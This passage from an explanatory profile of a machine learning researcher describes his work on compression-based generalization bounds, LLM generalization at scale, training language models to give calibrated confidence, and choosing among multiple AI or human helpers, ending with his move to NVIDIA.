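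error on new data ≤ error on training data + √[ (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n ]

where n is the number of training examples. A network with a short code has few rivals that are equally short, so it is unlikely to fit the data by luck.

Lotfi, Finzi, Kapoor and Potapczynski (joint first authors) and colleagues made the code very short in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022). They set the D weights to θ = θ₀ + Pw, where θ₀ is a random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w has far fewer than D entries, and they train only w. Anyone with the random seed can rebuild θ₀ and P, so only w needs storing. During training, they round the entries of w to a few values, which they also learn, and a standard code then uses fewer bits for the more common values.

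This compressed a network trained on the MNIST digits to 0.38 kilobytes, compared with 6.23 in the best earlier work of this kind. With 60,000 training images, the formula above allows test error to exceed training error by about 13 percentage points at 0.38 kilobytes and 54 at 6.23. Using a tighter version of the formula, the group proved that the network's test error was at most 11.6%.

| Dataset | Best earlier bound (%) | New bound (%) | New bound, starting from a pre-trained network (%) |
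|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 21.7 | 11.6 | 9.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 46.5 | 32.8 | 28.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9 | 58.2 | 35.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 94.6 | 81.3 |
| ImageNet | 96.5 | 93.5 | – |

The bounds in the bottom rows are weaker than the title suggests. Random guessing among ImageNet's thousand classes gives an error of 99.9%, so 93.5% is a real but very weak guarantee. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), the source of the earlier ImageNet figure, called its own bounds "far from tight" and suggested that an accurate network of 30 kilobytes would give a sharp one. Lotfi and colleagues got down to 46.3 kilobytes. At that size the simple formula allows a gap of only about 32 points, so most of the bound must come from the compressed network's errors on the training images.

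Lotfi and colleagues could have reported a much lower bound on CIFAR-10, 16.6%, by training on part of the data first and using the result as the prior for the rest. But they argue that such a bound explains very little, because nearly all the learning happens before it applies. The remaining data only serve to check the result, as a validation set would.

The case that compression explains generalization rests more on their experiments with shuffled data. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network compressed better than a plain network with the same 500,000 parameters and got a better bound. When they shuffled the pixels, which destroys the local patterns that convolutions rely on, the convolutional network compressed worse than the plain one. When they shuffled the labels, neither network could be compressed and every bound was 100%. Many researchers credit the randomness in ordinary training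 for good generalization, but it made almost no difference to the MNIST bound, which was 11.55% with it and 11.20% without it.

The paper acknowledges that its bounds favour networks with fewer parameters, even though larger ones tend to generalize better in practice. The bounds also cover only the compressed network, not the one people would use.

### Why larger language models generalize

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (2025), Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues studied how well large language models (LLMs) generalize as they get larger. Kapoor was the second author, after Finzi, who was by then at Carnegie Mellon University.

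The formula above assumes independent examples, but each word in a text depends on those before it. Whole documents can be treated as the independent examples, but a modern model has hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so one would have to compress it so much that it hardly worked. Finzi and colleagues instead bounded the error on each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it, since there are far more tokens than documents. They also proved a new inequality that gives a tighter bound when the model's losses vary little around the average implied by its own predictions.

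The other ingredient is how developers choose a model's size. For a fixed computing budget, a model does best with about 20 training tokens per parameter. So a model with ten times the parameters also gets ten times the data, and its description length *per token* stays the same. If N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and b the bits stored per parameter, the complexity is C ≈ (N/D)·b·log 2, and the gap between training loss and expected loss is at most

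C·log V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization gap

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and Σ measures the variation in the losses. The third term is the loss added by mixing a small probability of every token into the predictions, which limits the loss on any single token. The last term is the loss from rounding the parameters to b bits.

For a typical model with a vocabulary of 50,000 and 3 bits per parameter, C is about 1/9 and the four terms are roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1. They add up to 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Adding the training loss of around 2 gives a bound of 3.8, which is equivalent to choosing among 45 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 for the training loss and 50,000 for pure guessing. This bound is much more informative than the ImageNet result.

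They evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, leaving out the largest because it did not work properly after rounding. Loss variation and the quantization gap both shrank as the models grew, so the bound on the generalization gap shrank too. But these are the two smallest terms, and the two that make up most of the bound stayed the same.

To show that complexity itself falls, they needed a different way to measure what a model has learned. Suppose two people have identical untrained models. One sends the other the training text token by token, and both models train on each token as it arrives. Sending a token takes as many bits as the current model's loss on it, measured in bits, so the total is the area under the training curve. Subtracting the bits needed to send the same text with the finished model leaves an approximate upper limit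 on the information in the model, however many parameters it has. On Pythia, this limit grew roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so four times the data gave about twice the information in total and half as much per token.

On the models they tested, though, this second method gives worse bounds than counting bits. If the trend continues, it should start to give better ones only at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. "Provably" in the title therefore depends on the observation that training losses follow a smooth power law, and Finzi and colleagues say they can't explain why the curve has that shape. Their guarantee also covers only the next token after a passage of real text, not what a model writes when it continues from its own output.

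## How did he turn to language models, and what is his present role?

Kapoor's first papers on language models came out in 2024, in the fourth year of his PhD. In them he returned to the question of how confident a model should be in its answers, which he had earlier studied in image classifiers. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found that the open models of the time gave unreliable confidence estimates on open-ended questions, and that training on about a thousand graded answers made the estimates much more reliable.

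Kapoor shares first authorship with Nate Gruver, his co-author on a 2021 workshop paper about chaotic systems. An early version, *Calibration-Tuning*, appeared at a workshop in Malta in March 2024, and papers still cite it, including *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026). The full paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences.

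Others had already pursued this goal. In 2022 Lin, Hilton and Evans pointed out that users can't tell when a model's statement is false, and that with calibrated confidence they would know how much to trust it, even on questions that nobody can yet answer, such as economic forecasts. The same year, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Language models (mostly) know what they know* that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format. Some researchers concluded that a good prompt was enough to get calibrated confidence, but Kapoor and Gruver's group disagreed.

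### Why the probability of a sentence is a poor measure

A language model writes one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the text before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer:

p(answer) = p(token₁) · p(token₂ | token₁) · p(token₃ | token₁, token₂) · …

The probability a language model assigns to a whole answer is an unreliable measure of confidence because it shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 90%, a five-token answer gets 59% and a twenty-token answer 12%, though the longer one may be just as correct. Averaging over the tokens helps with length but not with wording. If a model puts 50% on "New York City" and 40% on "NYC", it is 90% confident in the city, but that confidence is split between the two wordings.

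One alternative is to draw ten answers and have another model count how many agree with the main one. This takes many times the computation, and the result depends on the sampling settings. If the model always picks the likeliest token, all ten answers are identical and its confidence is always 100%. Asking the model to state a probability takes less computation. Kapoor and colleagues tried both methods on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-like questions in 57 subjects. Sampling could give good calibration but was very weak at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Stated probabilities were better at this but poorly calibrated.

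### Calibration error and AUROC

These two abilities need separate measures. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct:

ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / N) · |confidenceⱼ − accuracyⱼ|

Here nⱼ is the number of answers in bin j and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 75% are correct, and 40 answers at 50% confidence, of which 40% are correct. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 percentage points.

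*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect ranking scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%. A model that gives every answer the same confidence also scores 50%, even if it is well calibrated.

### Training a model to grade answers

Each training example consists of a question, a model's own answer and a label marking that answer correct or incorrect. Kapoor and colleagues built about 20,000 examples using questions from 16 existing datasets. A program can grade multiple-choice answers by matching them to the key. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to grade open-ended answers, since it can mark "NYC" correct when the key is "New York City".

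They compared three ways of learning from these labels. The simplest, a *probe*, trains a small classifier on the language model's internal activations and leaves the model unchanged. The second also fine-tunes the language model, using *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, they have 65,536 entries in total, or 0.4% as many.

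The version that worked best replaces the separate classifier with a question about whether the proposed answer is correct, and uses LoRA to train the model to reply yes or no. The probability of "yes" is the model's confidence, and it depends much less on the answer's wording or length.

Training of this kind can pull a model away from what it learned before. So the objective also has a penalty for moving away from the original model:

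loss = −log p(correct label | question, answer) + κ · JSD(original, tuned)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how differently the two versions predict the tokens of the answer by comparing each version's predictions with the average of the two. κ sets the size of the penalty. JSD worked better than the Kullback–Leibler divergence in either direction. Calibration error was 10.8% with the penalty and 29.9% without it. One plausible reason is that the penalty keeps the model from fitting its few training examples too closely and becoming overconfident.

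The original model still writes the answers, so the training can't make them worse. But the system has to switch between two sets of weights, and Kapoor and colleagues would have preferred a single model that does both jobs.

They tested six models, including versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Training on a thousand graded examples was enough to beat methods that didn't use such training, and worked almost as well as training on 20,000. The gains from more data shrank after about 5,000 examples. The training set had almost no social science questions, but the confidence estimates were about as good for that subject as for others. The trained models also gave lower confidence on questions that have no answer.

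The method transferred less well to programming, which was not in the training data. The table shows results on 62 easy coding problems before and after training on the usual mixture of questions.

| Model | Problems solved (%) | ECE, before / after (%) | AUROC, before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.4 | 70.2 / 21.4 | 66.2 / 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0 | 52.7 / 56.1 | 47.1 / 70.2 |
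| Llama 2 7B | 3.2 | 41.0 / 46.4 | 56.9 / 80.0 |

All three models got better at ranking their solutions, but only one became better calibrated. Llama 2 solved only two problems, so its AUROC means little, and its calibration error shows it was still far too confident.

The grading is another weak point. In a check on five subjects, GPT-3.5's estimate of a model's accuracy differed from human graders' by an average of 8.7 percentage points. Simple text matching was off by an average of 16.8 points, though it did slightly better than GPT-3.5 in anatomy and mathematics. GPT-4 was off by an average of 4.5 points, but the group chose GPT-3.5 to save time and money. Some of the "correct" and "incorrect" labels on open-ended answers must therefore be wrong, both in training and in the tests.

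### Do models have special knowledge of their own errors?

A model trained to predict whether an answer is correct could judge the answer itself or rely on how hard the question is. To find out which the trained models were doing, Kapoor and colleagues kept the correctness labels but replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones, so a model could learn only which questions tended to be answered incorrectly. This model did surprisingly well, about as well as a probe, but much worse than one trained on the real answers. The full method therefore uses both the difficulty of the question and the content of the answer.

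Mistral 7B also ranked Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 7B did. This counts against the idea that a model's confidence depends on private access to its own state. The result is also useful because one good open model could supply confidence scores for many others, including commercial models whose weights are secret.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, reached the same conclusion with much larger models. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. These figures are weak evidence, though, because Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well. When the answers were also included in the input, Qwen was better at judging both models, probably because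 it could answer more of the questions itself.

Their results on training are stronger. They compared a judge trained on one model's graded answers with one trained on the answers of eight models. The table shows calibration error and AUROC, in percent, for judging two of those models on MMLU.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question, no training | 21.9 / 80.7 | 19.7 / 70.7 |
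| Stated probability, no training | 16.0 / 80.5 | 16.0 / 73.8 |
| Judge trained on that model's answers | 1.7 / 85.7 | 3.7 / 81.1 |
| Judge trained on eight models' answers | 2.3 / 89.0 | 2.9 / 86.5 |

On newer models, prompting alone left large calibration errors and training on graded answers removed most of them, which confirms the main claim of the 2024 paper. The shared judge was better at ranking than the judges trained on one model, though it had about eight times as many examples as each of them. Xiao and colleagues cite Kapoor and Gruver's paper as an example of training a model to judge its own answers, but that paper already included tests of models judging other models' answers.

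They are more cautious about new kinds of questions. Their judges carried over well to other models but less well to other datasets, where they needed recalibration on 5% of the new dataset. The 2024 coding results also support this caution.

In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues dispute part of the claim about self-knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activations or another model's. On the full test sets, they too found that a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a classifier could do well by detecting whether the *other* model would succeed.

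So they looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Here a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. The advantage grew in the deeper layers, which fits the idea that it comes from the model retrieving a particular fact from memory.

This test is hard for the outside model because any sign of its own success now points to the wrong prediction. That could explain some of the 5%. However, Ashuach and colleagues argue against a related explanation, and the mathematics questions showed no gap under the same conditions. The safest reading is that models may have a little private knowledge about whether they can recall a fact, but another model can still predict most of their errors. The main experiments used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest models of 2026.

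*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, building uncertainty into LoRA itself by replacing its fixed added parameters with a probability distribution. It uses ideas from Gaussian processes with inducing points, which Kapoor worked on at Uber. As the uncertainty shrinks to zero, the method becomes ordinary LoRA. On models of 7 to 30 billion parameters, it cut calibration error by up to 84% while using about 1.2 times the training resources. It makes a fine-tuned model's own predictions less overconfident, whereas Kapoor and Gruver's method trains a judge for finished answers, so neither directly replaces the other.

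### What people do with a confidence score

A calibrated confidence score helps only if people use it, so Kapoor and colleagues recruited 181 people to answer multiple-choice MMLU questions with help from Mistral 7B Instruct. Participants saw the model's answer and, in most conditions, a confidence score. Each condition had about 20 people, and each person answered 60 questions.

When shown scores from a trained model, participants agreed more often with high-confidence answers and less often with low-confidence ones. The untrained model's scores were mostly close together, so they did little to help people judge which answers to trust. Participants generally ignored random scores. They learned after each question whether they were right, which would have helped them notice that the random scores were useless.

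The model's confidence scores affected when people relied on it but had little effect on average accuracy. They mainly helped the weakest participants. The small average effect may be partly because some participants, according to their comments, distrusted any answer scored below 45% or 50%. But with four options a guess is right 25% of the time, so someone with no idea of the answer should follow a well-calibrated model even at 40%.

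The group first tried answers from GPT-3.5, on questions selected so that it did very well in most subjects. Participants sensibly accepted nearly all of the answers, so the researchers switched to a weaker model to see more variation. With a stronger model, a confidence score would be useful only for catching rare mistakes, and a study with 20 people per condition is too small to measure that well.

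### Choosing between several helpers

Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, took up the decision itself: which of several people or AI systems should answer a given question? Kapoor shares first authorship with Umang Bhatt, a coauthor of the calibration paper. They measure how much the choice matters with a ratio:

appropriateness = accuracy with the best agent for each topic / accuracy with agents chosen at random

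Suppose one agent scores 0.9 on the first half of the questions and 0.5 on the second, and another does the reverse. The best assignment scores 0.9 and a random one 0.7, so the ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or 1.29. If both agents score 0.7 everywhere, the ratio is 1 and choosing between them gains nothing.

The ratio is also 1.29 if one agent scores 0.9 on everything and the other scores 0.5. In that case, a system for assigning questions is unnecessary because the better agent can answer them all. Comparing the best assignment with the best single agent would distinguish the two cases.

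These accuracies aren't known in advance, so the method estimates them from a running tally of right and wrong answers, with a prior much like the one in Kapoor's work on image labels. It then accounts for cost and excludes unavailable agents. The ranking uses each agent's accuracy on the current topic multiplied by its overall accuracy. At equal cost, an agent with 0.8 on both (a product of 0.64) would rank above a specialist with 0.9 on the topic and 0.5 overall (0.45), even though the specialist is more likely to answer correctly.

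The paper's user study had 80 participants and used mathematics questions at three levels. Participants could answer a question themselves or give up points to delegate it to Llama 3 70B or to a simulated person of average ability. If they delegated, they had to accept the helper's answer.

| Condition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No helpers (pilot study) | about 60 |
| Free choice of helper | 58 |
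| Suggested helper | about 61 |
| Suggested helper, forced to hand over after an error | 65.2 |

Access to helpers did not improve accuracy when people chose for themselves, and suggestions only brought them back to about where they would have been alone. Accuracy rose when anyone who got a question wrong had to give the next one on that topic to a helper. Better assignment may not explain all of the gain. Giving every question to whichever of the two helpers was better at that level would have scored about 62%. People who were better than average could raise this by answering their own questions, but Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the rule also made participants more alert.

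### His positions on trusting language models

Kapoor does not appear to have given an interview or published a talk or post of his own on AI safety. His known positions come from joint papers, so they may not reflect his own views in every detail.

Kapoor and colleagues want language models to give a usable level of confidence with their answers. One of their NeurIPS slides, titled "Answers without Confidence are not Actionable", shows an AI system recommending non-toxic glue for pizza sauce and adding that it is 100% confident. In the paper, they argue that people need to know a model's uncertainty to make reasonable decisions, especially to guard against rare but serious mistakes. They expected that developers might eventually have to build this ability into pre-training or alignment, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour.

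They also limit their claims to factual questions. Much of what people ask language models to write has no single correct answer, and the group warns that confidence scores could mislead people in those cases. The orchestration paper adds that using AI systems for everything could cause harm, and that it is unclear whether assigning tasks among several agents helps in general.

### NVIDIA

Kapoor first worked at NVIDIA as an applied research intern in Santa Clara, California, from June to August 2024, shortly after he and his coauthors posted the calibration paper. According to his CV, he studied the robustness of language models and in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. The CV does not link any of his papers to the internship. His other 2024 publication, on which he was fourth of seven authors, was about uncertainty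 in estimates of how well a treatment works when it changes over time.

He returned to the company in July 2025, two months after finishing his PhD, as a research scientist in New York. The CV, as of August 2025, lists his subject as reasoning in large language models, and no later public page appears to confirm or change this. In December 2025, his publication list on csauthors.net had no paper newer than the orchestration and compute-optimal papers from that spring, both of which he wrote before taking the job.
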